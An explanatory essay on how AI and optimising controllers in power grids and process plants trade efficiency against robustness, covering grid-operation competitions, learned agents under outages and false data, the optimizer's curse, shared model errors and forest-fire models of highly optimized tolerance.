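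The margin was much smaller on the track with unfamiliar energy mixes, where an expert system with a list of 200 actions scored 49.32 against Baidu's 51.06. The learned agents in the top ten were also hybrids, because they simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues concluded that AI would work better as an operator's assistant than as a fully autonomous controller. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an assistant of this kind that ranks switching options in less than a second and leaves the choice to the operator.

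### What a survival score measures

The competitions provide little evidence about peak efficiency. None of the 2020 agents earned points for continuously reducing energy losses, so the scores reflect how long each agent avoided failure.

They also do not measure how gracefully a grid fails. An episode would end whether the agent cut off 1% of customers to save the rest or blacked out everyone. Marot and colleagues thought some of the lost weeks were nearly impossible to complete without further options, such as load shedding, that the agents lacked. A control room with staged load shedding could have limited some of those collapses to partial losses.

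The same problem can arise in training. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several reward functions for an agent that searches ahead through possible action sequences. A simple reward for survival worked best, keeping a 14-substation grid running for an average of 7,937 five-minute steps out of a possible 8,064 (four weeks). A reward with several objectives reached only 4,484. Survival is a clear target, but rewarding it treats small and large failures alike, as does the fixed penalty that Chamon and colleagues analysed.

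The opponent in these competitions is also fairly mild. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes an opponent that attacks about once a day on average and never makes simultaneous attacks. The organisers worried that a more aggressive opponent would make the game unrealistic and discourage participants. A good score therefore does not show that an agent can handle two lines failing together, a common way for a disturbance to exceed what a grid's planners allowed for.

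### Later tests with missing lines

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, shows how quickly a good score can drop. Its main learned agent used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to control a simulated 14-substation grid. The comparison controller was a "greedy" search, which simulates every available action and picks the one that gives the lowest maximum line load. The figures below are the average share of each episode that the grid survived.

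| Controller | No opponent | Opponent removes lines |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 20.90% | 1.92% |
| Greedy search | 100.00% | 9.03% |
| Learned agent | 87.31% | 4.69% |
| Learned agent, opponent in training | 57.89% | 5.74% |
| Learned agent that sees only line loads | 96.01% | 4.18% |
| Learned agent with a small, robust set of actions | 56.23% | 5.38% |

No controller completed an episode against the opponent. The learned agent lasted about 31 hours on average, and the greedy search about 60. Machine learning alone does not explain these failures, because the greedy search had performed perfectly without an opponent. Both controllers chose actions that suited the grid's current state, without requiring that the grid could survive the loss of another line.

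The last three rows come close to a direct test of efficiency against robustness. Showing the agent only line loads raised its survival in normal conditions by almost nine percentage points but slightly reduced it under attack. Training with an opponent lowered normal survival by 29 points and raised survival under attack by one point. An owner who judged the agents on ordinary months would choose the one shown only line loads.

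This is weaker evidence of an unavoidable trade-off than it looks. The differences under attack are small, and some designs ranked differently under other training settings. The agent trained against an opponent also seems to have learned poorly in general, and more training did not help. In the 2020 competition, better-resourced teams produced agents that did well in both conditions.

Some rule-based controllers also gained robustness without losing normal performance on the grids tested. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes a rule-based controller that looks for actions that would keep the grid stable even if one more line disconnected. This change and a rule that returns the grid to its original layout raised the controller's score by 27%, to about the same level as a learned agent's. In the 2025 graph-network study, a search-based controller of this kind also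 outperformed a greedy one both with and without outages.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested AI controllers on a small grid in episodes of 200 steps, or about 17 hours. A plain learned agent survived an average of 164 steps in normal conditions and about 50 after a forced line outage. A second version split decisions between two levels and simulated each action before carrying it out, rejecting any that would overload a line. It survived all 200 steps in each of the 20 outage episodes, but a controller that fails in one episode out of seven would still complete 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

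### Where learned control does better

Zetto and colleagues report the strongest recent result for a learned controller on the 14-substation grid. Their best agent survived 98.43% of the time, compared with 91.80% for a refined version of proximal policy optimisation and 10.5% for taking no action. Searching ahead helps because an action that relieves one line now may overload another an hour later.

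The test episodes came from the same collection as the training episodes, so this result is evidence of skill in familiar conditions. The average alone also does not show that some episodes failed early. Survival fell short of the full four weeks by an average of 127 steps, with a standard deviation of 515. This would fit, for example, a controller that completes 16 of 17 episodes and loses the grid about a week early in the other. Zetto and colleagues did not compare their agent with a greedy search, which completed every opponent-free episode in the 2025 survey, though on a somewhat easier set-up.

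The main advantage of a learned policy may be speed. In the survey, the learned agent took about 2 milliseconds to choose an action, and the greedy search took about 370. Both are fast enough for decisions every five minutes on a small grid. But the number of possible switching actions grows so quickly with grid size that a search can't try them all on a large grid, and a policy that narrows them to a few promising ones becomes more useful.

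So far, however, learned agents have done poorly on larger grids without a lot of help. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of month-long tasks built with grid operators. The best agent kept the 14-substation grid running for 99% of the month, but in the main comparison no agent exceeded 29% on the grids with 36 and 118 substations. On one of the 118-substation grids, the best result was 19% even without an opponent, which suggests that size and difficulty caused much of the drop. Training was limited to 48 hours, so these scores are baselines rather than the best that learning can achieve.

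A human-written rule accounted for much of the success on the small grid, raising survival from 74% to 99%. It told the agent to do nothing until a line reached 95% of its capacity. Avoiding unnecessary actions reduces mistakes, but a controller that waits until 95% may have little room left if a neighbouring line then fails. Marchesini and colleagues found that the successful agents nevertheless tended to keep large margins across the grid as a whole. The reward in these simulations counted overloads as well as cost, which gave agents a reason to keep capacity free that a reward based only on cost would not provide.

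### Language models and faulty measurements

Researchers have also begun to test language models as grid controllers. *FLARE* (2026) used small open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, to restore power on a simulated local network. Changing the network's layout, its demand or its share of small local generators had no consistent effect on the models' average regret, which measures how far a decision falls short of the best one.

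That result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the models can cope with other changes. Their safety also depended on a separate check that simulated the physics of each proposed action. The check rejected 15,706 actions, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and no unsafe action reached the network. Changes to the software around a model sometimes mattered more than changes to the grid. When the smallest model lost its memory of earlier steps, its average regret rose by 0.514, while the regret of most other models barely changed.

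A controller can meet unfamiliar conditions even on a familiar grid if its measurements are wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, fed false data to a learned agent while the simulated grid behaved normally. In one test, individual measurements randomly dropped to zero or took wrong values for about half an hour at a time. When a new fault had a 20% chance of appearing at each step, the agent still kept the grid running about 95% as long as usual. In another test, an attacker adjusted the measurements at every step by up to 10%, an error that standard checks may not detect. The agent's survival time and total reward stayed above 90% of normal.

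The third test used an attacker that had learned when to interfere and which false values to send. The agent's survival time and total reward fell below 30% of normal. The attacker changed only 53 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps, while the heaviest random faults changed 34 and did far less damage. The harm depended on which decisions changed and when, so an engineer who had tested the agent only with random faults would have judged it robust.

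## Why minimising modelled risk can raise real risk

A controller can make a large failure more likely without false data or an unfamiliar grid, simply by working as designed. The argument for this has five premises:

1. An optimising controller minimises expected loss as its model computes it.
2. The model leaves out some disturbances and some dependencies between parts.
3. Optimisation uses up any margin that has no value in the model.
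4. When a controller chooses among many options, it tends to pick ones whose risk the model understates.
5. Tight coupling turns a small breach of a limit into a large loss.

If $m$ is the margin, the real risk is

$$R(m)=R_{\text{modelled}}(m)+R_{\text{missing}}(m)$$

and the controller's calculation contains only $R_{\text{modelled}}$. Real risk can therefore rise while modelled risk stays level or falls. Whether it does so at a particular plant depends on how far each premise holds there.

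### What the model covers

Optimising controllers minimise modelled loss, and reinforcement learning does the same within its simulator. The loss usually penalises both failures and running below the limit, so a controller can often reduce the total by leaving less margin.

Every model also has gaps, many of which engineers know about. Besides approximate equations and outside disturbances, *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that the limit in the model may differ from the real one and that the controller may misjudge the plant's current state. Designers normally leave some margin for all of these.

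Gaps that nobody has allowed for are more dangerous. In a simulation in *ARRTOC* (2023), the optimiser's calculation assumed that the control loops below it could hold any set point. The set point with the highest calculated profit was an "extremely poor choice" in operation, because ordinary disturbances kept pushing the process outside its constraints.

The argument applies only to omissions that hide danger and matter more as the margin shrinks. Some omissions are harmless or even err on the safe side. The load-shedding example above ignored the small drop in demand that comes with a lower frequency, which made the shortfall look slightly worse than it was. Other missing risks do not depend on the margin, such as an earthquake that would wreck the plant at any set point.

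### How better control uses up the margin

Suppose a plant earns more with every extra tonne it processes. Its most profitable throughput is then the highest its limits allow. Some variables have their best value short of a limit, but Soliman, Swartz and Baker (2008), in *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, state that the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where constraints intersect.

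For a constraint $g(x)\le 0$, the best operating point $x^*$ satisfies

$$\lambda\, g(x^*)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

where $\lambda$ is the shadow price, the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. Either the plant sits exactly on the limit, or relaxing the limit would bring no gain. An optimal plan therefore leaves a gap below a limit only when closing the gap would earn nothing.

An active constraint is a limit at which the plant should operate. Skogestad (2026) writes in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* that following these constraints as they change is usually the most important part of running a plant economically. Following them doesn't require AI or even a plant model. One of Skogestad's examples uses simple feedback loops and switches to keep a gas separator at its maximum throughput, whichever valve or compressor is the bottleneck.

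A plant has to operate some distance from a hard limit, called the back-off, because real measurements fluctuate. An earlier survey of industrial control, Skogestad (2023), gives the cost of a back-off $B$ as $\lambda B$. It describes the "squeeze and shift" rule as the standard way to reduce that cost. Engineers first improve control so that the process varies less, then move the set point closer to the limit.

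Suppose the limit is 100, normal variation has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3, and the owner allows breaches 1% of the time. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the set point is

$$s=100-2.33\,\sigma$$

or about 93. A better controller halves the deviation to 1.5, and the set point moves to about 96.5. The modelled breach rate is still 1%. At a shadow price of €1,000 per unit per day, the owner gains about €3,500 a day.

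A surge of 5 units that is missing from the model would raise the average level to 98 under the old arrangement, which is within the limit, but to 101.5 under the new one, which is over it.

| Arrangement | Set point | Breach rate in normal conditions | Breach rate during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original control | 93.0 | 1% | 25% |
| Better control, same set point | 93.0 | 0.0002% | 9% |
| Better control, set point moved | 96.5 | 1% | 84% |

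Better control would have made the plant safer, both in normal conditions and during the surge, if the set point had stayed at 93. The added risk came from moving the set point, which gave up that safety gain, and some of the original protection against surges, for more production. If the surge is present 1% of the time, the real breach rate rises from about 1.2% to 1.8%.

Back-off calculations work well for the variation they include. *Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) simulated an economic controller whose optimum lay on the boundary. With the boundary moved inwards by three standard deviations, the two variables crossed the original boundary in 0.10% and 0.20% of readings, close to the predicted 0.125%.

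A stricter measure of modelled risk does not solve the problem either. A cap on how often breaches occur does not limit how large they are, as with the robust controller described earlier. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes a safer constraint, conditional value at risk, which averages the worst cases. In the example above, requiring the worst 1% of readings to average no more than 100 would put the set point at 92 with the old controller and 96 with the new one. The surge would still raise the average reading with the new controller to 101, because the worst cases come from the same model.

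A Belgian project shows how this can work on a real grid. The grid operator, Elia, contracts reserve capacity to cover sudden gaps between supply and demand. It used to set the amount once a year. In *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested machine-learning methods that set it a day ahead from forecasts of weather, demand and other conditions. The figures below are for one of these methods and for upward reserve, which covers shortages.

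| Periods | Fixed reserve | Share of periods not covered | Daily reserve | Share of periods not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 1,417 MW | 0.14% | 1,457 MW | 0.11% |
| Calmest fifth | 1,417 MW | 0.04% | 1,304 MW | 0.09% |

The learned method moved reserves to the periods that needed them most. The two fully dynamic methods also reduced the average upward reserve requirement by 52 to 64 MW. On this evidence the learned method is an improvement. But in calm periods the grid lost 113 MW of reserve that was not needed to meet the 99.9% reliability target but could have covered events missing from the model. One year of test data can't show how often such events happen.

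European rules require the reserve to also cover the largest single failure, whatever its estimated probability, which limits how far the reserve can shrink. Elia (2020) described dynamic sizing as already in use, and the explanatory note to its operating rules (Elia, 2023) includes an annex on its machine-learning algorithms.

Optimisation does not remove slack that has a value in the model. In Skogestad's gas separator, a wider gap between two pressure set points lets the vessel store more gas when a compressor reaches its maximum speed. This delays the need to cut production, so the designer has an economic reason to keep the buffer.

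### The optimizer's curse

Estimates of risk contain errors, and a search for the lowest estimate tends to find one that is too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions in general.

Suppose a controller can choose among ten settings, each with a true risk of 1%. The model estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. None of the estimates is biased, but the lowest of the ten will on average be

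$$1-1.54\times 0.3\approx 0.54$$

per cent. The chosen setting looks almost twice as safe as it is. With three settings the lowest estimate averages 0.75%, and with thirty it averages 0.39%, so a wider search gives a more misleading result. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning, in which a model matches its training data better than it predicts new data.

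The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation results for a choice among three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original figure for a separation of one was 0.22, so they had underestimated how much of the effect remains when the options differ.

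*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. In the example with ten settings, the controller could not have chosen better, even though its estimate was misleading.

The estimate can still raise real risk if the owner acts on it. Suppose company policy allows a risk of 1%. With the estimate at 0.54%, the owner can raise output until the estimate reaches 1%. If the error stays the same, the true risk is then about 1.46%.

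The choice itself gets worse when the model describes some options less accurately than others. Suppose a familiar setting has a known risk of 1%. Five untried settings have a true risk of 1.3%, which the model estimates with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each untried setting has a 27% chance of looking safer than the familiar one, and the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.726^5\approx 0.80$$

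The controller will therefore pick a more dangerous setting four times out of five. This combination is likely in practice because settings far from the training data tend to have the largest errors.

Kettunen and Salo (2017), in *Estimation of Downside Risks in Project Portfolio Selection*, found that selection also distorts estimates of bad outcomes. In their example, a manager picks the ten best-looking projects out of 40. The usual calculation gives the portfolio a 5% chance of being worth less than 115. After Kettunen and Salo allowed for the selection, that 5% threshold fell to 105. On their figures, the real chance of ending below 115 is about 70%. They also proved that, for projects of similar type, a stricter risk limit improves the estimated worst case by more than the true one, so it reduces risk by less than the manager would believe.

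There is a known correction, which moves each estimate towards the value that an analyst would have expected beforehand:

$$\hat r=\beta\, r_{\text{est}}+(1-\beta)\,\mu,\qquad \beta=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average risk of such settings, $\tau$ the standard deviation of their true risks and $\sigma$ that of the estimation error. If $\mu$ is 1%, $\tau$ is 0.1 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 0.3 percentage points, then $\beta=0.1$ and an estimate of 0.54% becomes 0.95%. The owner would then have little apparent safety margin to give up for efficiency. But an owner needs a record of past failures to know $\mu$ and $\tau$, and large failures are rare.

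More data reduces the errors but does not eliminate the bias. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of an over-optimistic result does not vanish as the sample grows.

### Errors that many sites share

If one flaw lowers the estimates for all ten settings by the same amount, the controller still ranks the settings correctly. Kettunen and Salo found that selection causes no bias in a portfolio's expected value when the errors are perfectly correlated. But all the estimates are still too low, and other sites using the same model share the error.

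Suppose ten plants each have a 1% chance per year of shutting down because of an event that their models omit. If the shutdowns are independent, three or more plants will shut down in the same year about once in 8,800 years. If all ten use one vendor's model and the same omitted event shuts them all down, they will shut down together about once a century. Each plant shuts down equally often in both cases, so an inspector who looked at one plant at a time could not tell the difference.

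A model that treats failures as independent can greatly underestimate the chance of joint failure, even when the failures are only partly correlated. If each of ten plants has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a tenth of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, all ten will fail together about once in 1,000 years. Multiplying the ten probabilities as if they were independent gives a chance of $10^{-20}$ per year.

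The same mistake can occur inside a single network. To size the Belgian reserves, De Vos and colleagues simulated hundreds of years of power-station outages and assumed the outages were independent. Belgium then had five nuclear units of about a gigawatt each. Suppose two such units each have a 0.1% chance of tripping in a given hour. If the trips are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is one in a million. If 5% of one unit's trips also bring down the other, because of a shared line or the same storm, it is one in 20,000.

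Britain's grid operator, NESO, faced this problem when it proposed lowering the grid's minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) defends the proposal. NESO took the probabilities of single losses from recent outage and fault records. Simultaneous losses are too rare for that, so it estimated their probabilities statistically and chose cautious values. It concluded that the lower minimum would not materially increase the remaining risk over the coming year.

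NESO uses the same underlying simulation functions for this policy analysis, for day-ahead planning and in the control room. It presents this as an advantage because policy and operation then agree, but one wrong assumption would affect all three. A consultancy rebuilt the simulation in different software and got the same results. This makes a coding error unlikely, but it would not reveal a wrong assumption that both versions share.

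### From a breached limit to a large loss

The cost of a breach depends on how tightly the system is coupled. In the back-off example, moving the set point earns the owner about €1.27 million a year. If one unmodelled surge occurs each year and any excess flows into a storage tank at a cost of €10,000 per unit, the move raises the average cost of the surge from about €5,000 to €16,000, so the owner is right to make it.

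If any breach trips the plant, moving the set point raises the chance of a trip during the surge from 25% to 84%. The extra production is no longer worthwhile if a trip costs more than about €2.2 million. In a tightly coupled network, the total cost can easily exceed that, though the owner may pay only part of it.

Como defines a "margin of resilience" to measure how well a network withstands disturbances to its inflows and capacities. Como shows that, for certain networks, controllers using only local information can achieve the largest margin the layout allows. Efficient control and a large margin are therefore compatible in principle, if someone makes the margin a goal.

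### Objections and replies

Engineers often add missing risks to their models. De Vos and colleagues, for example, included the possible failure of a power cable between Belgium and Britain before the cable had opened. But adding a disturbance to the model may restore little of the margin. If the surge of 5 units occurs 1% of the time and the controller's model includes it, the set point that keeps total breaches at 1% falls only from 96.5 to about 95.9. The surge still takes the average level over the limit, because a cap on the breach rate allows a rare event however much damage it does. The model must therefore also account for the damage from a breach.

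Robust optimisation, which prepares for a range of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate, reduces the gap between modelled and real risk but does not eliminate it. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) tested two robust methods on a standard stock-ordering problem, and both performed worse than predicted. The shortfall was smaller when the model allowed the uncertainty to depend on the decision, as it does when a plant moves closer to its limits, but the calculation took longer.

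A larger safety factor is a stronger reply, since it protects against surprises that nobody has listed. But a back-off of three standard deviations still shrinks when control improves. In the example, the set point rises from 91 to 95.5, and a surge of 5 units again crosses the limit on average. A fixed back-off of 7 units would not shrink, but it would cost the owner €7,000 a day at the assumed shadow price. Managers will see that cost every day but may not see the benefit for years.

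Controllers can also learn from near misses. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes the production of an antibody drug, where the most profitable value of one quality measure is also the lowest acceptable value. Disturbances repeatedly push the product below this limit, and the manufacturer must reject it. A separate module uses live data to adjust the margin above the limit, to minimise the combined cost of rejected product and of operating away from the optimum.

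This works because breaches there are frequent and each one does limited damage. A once-a-decade surge has a 61% chance of not appearing in any given five years. A smaller margin also means fewer warnings. With the set point at 93, three out of four surges stay below the limit, and engineers can study them as near misses. At 96.5, only one in six stays below it.

Human operators work from wrong models too, so a controller should be compared with the method it replaces. In Belgium, the old fixed reserve gave less protection than the learned method in the riskiest periods. People's advantage is that different crews tend to make different mistakes and rarely use all the margin, whereas an optimiser applies the same error precisely and at every site. Relying on people as a safeguard may also become harder over time. HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems*, an opinion article, argues that the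 more reliable a model is in routine conditions, the more it erodes operators' ability to step in when it fails, but gives no data on the size of the effect.

### Where the argument fails

The argument is weak where coupling is loose, as the storage-tank example shows. It is also weaker when a company spends part of a saving on a different kind of protection. For example, NESO paired its proposal for lower inertia with 200 MW of extra fast-acting reserve, and expected the package to make the grid both more secure and cheaper to run.

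A well-tested model is another exception, as long as the tests cover the conditions in which the controller will operate. NESO compares its simulations with recorded disturbances, and the simulations closely reproduced the frequency during a major event on 14 March 2025. That is good evidence for the model's physics, but weaker evidence about a grid with 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds of inertia, because the old minimum of 120 was still in force. It also provides little evidence of how often two large losses will coincide.

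The energy regulator, Ofgem, accepted that the original proposal met the criteria for balancing cost against risk. But after a consultation and an independent review, it withheld approval and asked for clearer evidence on the simulations and probabilities. Under its revised plan, NESO lowers the minimum inertia in stages, takes measurements at each one, and can pause or reverse the change. It can therefore test the model's predictions at each new level before reducing the margin further.

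## Designs tuned to expected hazards: the forest-fire model

Owners have to decide where to put margin as well as how much to keep. A water utility can install more isolation valves in some districts than in others, and a grid company can build spare lines in one region and not another. An efficient plan puts most of the protection where trouble is most likely. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998), Carlson and Doyle used a simple model of forest fires to study how such a plan affects the size of failures. They use the term highly optimized tolerance (HOT) for systems that design or evolution has tuned for high output despite known hazards.

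### Trees, sparks and firebreaks

The forest is a square grid, and each site either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands at random. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring sites, and stops at empty sites. Coupling is therefore total within a patch of connected trees and absent between patches. The yield $Y$ is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards:

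$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the share planted and $\langle f\rangle$ the share that burns, averaged over all possible sparks.

If a forester plants at random, the yield rises until about 59% of the sites hold trees. Near this critical density, connected clusters begin to span the grid, and further planting lowers the yield. A forester who leaves lines of empty sites as firebreaks can plant far more densely.

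Carlson and Doyle used a 32 by 32 grid where sparks were most likely in one corner and quickly became rarer away from it. In one design, they filled the grid with trees except for straight firebreaks, and searched for their best number and position. In another, they started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This method tried only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts but still reached yields above 0.9. Both methods produced small patches of trees where sparks were common and large ones where sparks were rare.

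The fire sizes had a power-law tail, which means that each tenfold increase in size made a fire rarer by the same factor. Very large fires were therefore much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The sparks followed the tail of a normal distribution, so the power law came from the design.

These forests were very sensitive to flaws. Suppose a firebreak separates a patch of 10 trees, where sparks are frequent, from a patch of 300 trees, where they are rare. One stray tree in the firebreak joins the two patches, and a spark in the small patch now burns 311 trees instead of 10. In a randomly planted forest, one extra tree hardly changes the fire statistics.

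The forests were also sensitive to changes in where sparks fall. When sparks fall evenly on a forest optimised for a normal distribution, a patch's chance of burning is proportional to its size, so the largest patches burn most often. For a learned controller, the assumed spark distribution corresponds to the simulated training episodes, and a change in the sparks is a distribution shift.

In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle (2002) describe such systems as "robust yet fragile", meaning that they withstand the disturbances their designer planned for but are vulnerable to rare events and design flaws. They regard the two properties as inevitably linked. A designer can also plan for flaws or for several sparks at once by giving up some yield. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often operate systems below peak performance. In their simulations, this did not remove the tail of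 large fires, because fire sizes still followed a power law at densities below the optimal one.

### Why rare hazards get large patches

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model, in which patches can have any size. Let $p(\mathbf r)$ be the probability density of a spark at position $\mathbf r$, and $s(\mathbf r)$ the size of the patch there, as a fraction of the forest. In $d$ dimensions the expected yield is

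$$Y=1-\int p(\mathbf r)\,s(\mathbf r)\,d^dr-agd\int s(\mathbf r)^{-1/d}\,d^dr$$

The first integral is the expected loss to fire. The second is the cost of the firebreaks, where $a$ is the cost per unit of length and $g$ depends on the shape of the patches. Smaller patches have more boundary per unit of area, so this cost rises as $s$ falls.

At the best patch size, a small change in $s$ brings no gain. Setting the derivative to zero at each point gives

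$$p=ag\,s^{-(d+1)/d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\left(\frac{ag}{p}\right)^{d/(d+1)}$$

In two dimensions, patch size is proportional to $p^{-2/3}$, so a region the designer thinks is eight times less likely to be hit gets patches $8^{2/3}=4$ times as large.

Suppose a forest has an exposed half and a sheltered half, and the forester expects eight out of nine sparks to land in the exposed half. If the optimal patch size in the exposed half, given the cost of firebreaks, is 0.5% of the forest, the optimal size in the sheltered half is 2%. The firebreaks take up 1.33% of the forest. The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of about 0.89% each. The table gives the expected loss to fire under both plans.

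| Share of sparks in the exposed half | Tuned patches | Equal patches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 9, as expected | 0.67% | 0.89% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.25% | 0.89% |
| 1 in 9 | 1.83% | 0.89% |

If the forecast is right, tuning cuts losses by a quarter. If it is reversed, losses are about twice those of the equal plan, and the chance that a fire destroys a 2% patch rises from one in nine to eight in nine. The tuned plan still loses less than the equal plan if at least 74% of the sparks land in the exposed half, so an owner with good records has reason to use them. The danger comes from regions with no record of trouble, where the designer has the least evidence and provides the least protection. A region thought 1,000 times safer would get patches 100 times larger, if there were room for them.

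### Large losses from a correct model

The previous section's argument about modelled risk depended on something missing from the model. Newman and colleagues showed that maximising average yield leads to large fires even when the assumed spark distribution is exactly right and every firebreak is intact.

The probability of a fire of size $s$ is the probability that a spark lands where patches have that size. Let $A(p)$ be the area where the spark density exceeds $p$. Then the probability density of fire sizes is

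$$\rho(s)=p\,\left|\frac{dA}{dp}\right|\left|\frac{dp}{ds}\right|$$

(This $\rho$ is not the planting density.) In two dimensions the optimal patch size means that $p\propto s^{-3/2}$, so $|dp/ds|\propto s^{-5/2}$. For normally distributed sparks with widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ and a peak density $p_0$, the area is $A=2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y\ln(p_0/p)$. The product $p\,|dA/dp|$ is then constant, which leaves

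$$\rho(s)\propto s^{-5/2}$$

In $d$ dimensions the exponent is $-(2+1/d)$. The probability of a fire of size $s$ or larger falls more slowly, with an exponent of $-(1+1/d)$, or $-3/2$ in two dimensions. Simulations by Newman and colleagues on a grid of 128 by 128 sites agreed well with this exponent.

On these figures, only one fire in 1,000 is at least 100 times larger than the smallest, but such fires account for about a tenth of the expected loss. A designer who looks only at the average has no particular reason to avoid them, because one fire that burns 50% of the forest counts the same as a hundred that burn 0.5%. Newman and colleagues compare this with gambling, where a player who always maximises the expected return is certain to be ruined eventually.

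Their remedy is to give large losses extra weight. They call it "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The designer keeps the total amount of firebreak fixed and maximises the average of a utility function:

$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary yield. Below 1, each further loss of the same size reduces utility more than the last, and below 0, the utility of losing everything is minus infinity. At $\alpha=-3$, losing half the forest reduces utility about 19 times as much as losing a tenth of it, compared with five times at $\alpha=1$.

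In two dimensions the best patch sizes now satisfy

$$p\,s^{3/2}(1-s)^{\alpha-1}=\lambda$$

where the constant $\lambda$ depends on the amount of firebreak available. For small patches the factor $(1-s)^{\alpha-1}$ is close to 1, and the earlier result still holds. For large patches it limits the size. If patches in an exposed region cover 10% of the forest, a region eight times less likely to be hit would get patches of 40% in the ordinary design, but only about 25% with $\alpha=-3$.

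On a 128 by 128 grid, Newman and colleagues calculated an average yield of 0.904 for the pure optimum, 0.900 at $\alpha=-3$ and 0.888 at $\alpha=-5$. The latter two designs reduced average yield by 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, but they eliminated fires that destroyed the whole forest and made other very large fires much rarer.

The loss in yield is small partly because the yield curve is flat at its peak, so the first small changes to the layout reduce yield by almost nothing. A plant that runs at the edge of a constraint loses the full shadow price for every unit it backs off, starting with the first, so the forest figures may be a poor guide to what a refinery would lose. Newman and colleagues say that the loss could be larger in other versions of the model, for example where firebreaks are expensive.

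They also conjectured that COLD designs would cope better with gaps in firebreaks and with changes in the sparks, because their largest patches are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The protection also depends on the designer's probability estimates, as it does in the resilient controller of Chamon and colleagues, so a region wrongly thought safe still gets larger patches than it should.

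### Short memories and divided ownership

A designer has to estimate the spark distribution from experience, and recent experience may contain no rare events. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated the consequences with a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced with occasional random changes and competed for space. The program scored "tortoises" on their average yield over all possible sparks and "hares" on their yield after a single spark, which struck the same site in every hare forest. Forests with yields below 0.4 died, except that the program always kept the best 50 of each type.

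The hares lost their firebreaks in areas where sparks were rare, because firebreaks there took up space and almost never helped. This gave them higher yields for long periods, and they took nearly all the places. When a spark landed in an unprotected area, the hares failed together because they had become almost identical, much like the ten plants that share one vendor's model. Their population collapsed to 50. The tortoises survived and multiplied, but the hares soon overtook them again.

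Zhou and colleagues modelled biological evolution, but they note that the same set-up could describe competition between technologies or companies. A controller repeatedly retuned to the latest operating data resembles a hare, and so does a manager judged on one year's results. In one variation, the researchers replaced the tortoises with forests that, like the hares, faced one spark at a time but changed more slowly. These forests also developed protective firebreaks, though they took longer. In this model, slower tuning can therefore partly substitute for a longer record.

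The model also assumes that one designer controls the whole system, which is rarely true of infrastructure. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided a forest of 128 by 128 sites into equal squares. Each square's owner maximised their own yield minus the cost of planting. Lightning was most likely in one corner. A single owner concentrated firebreaks in that corner and left most of the forest undivided. Separate owners also built firebreaks elsewhere to keep out their neighbours' fires, and some neighbours built them jointly. With only 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly.

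Many of these firebreaks were wasteful for the forest as a whole, but they helped when the forecast was wrong. When Vorobeychik and colleagues moved the centre of the lightning to random places, forests with between 16 and 1,024 owners were much less fragile than the single-owner forest. Those with fewer than about 256 owners also stayed close to the best possible total value when lightning struck as expected.

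However, dividing the forest among more owners steadily raised the 90th percentile of fire size, because no owner took full account of the danger to others. With 4,096 owners, the total value was almost zero when planting cost nothing. If real networks behave like this forest, a company that replaces several regional controllers with one central optimiser should expect smaller failures from the hazards it has modelled, but more trouble when its forecasts are wrong.

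### Self-organised criticality as a rival explanation

Power laws can also arise without a designer. The best-known explanation is self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves to a critical point, where a small event can set off a chain reaction of almost any size. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, explain it with a model sandpile. Grains land on a grid one at a time. When the pile on a site reaches a threshold, it topples and passes grains to its neighbours, which may topple too. Grains leave only at the edge of the grid. Over time the pile reaches a state in which one more grain may do nothing or cause an avalanche across the whole grid.

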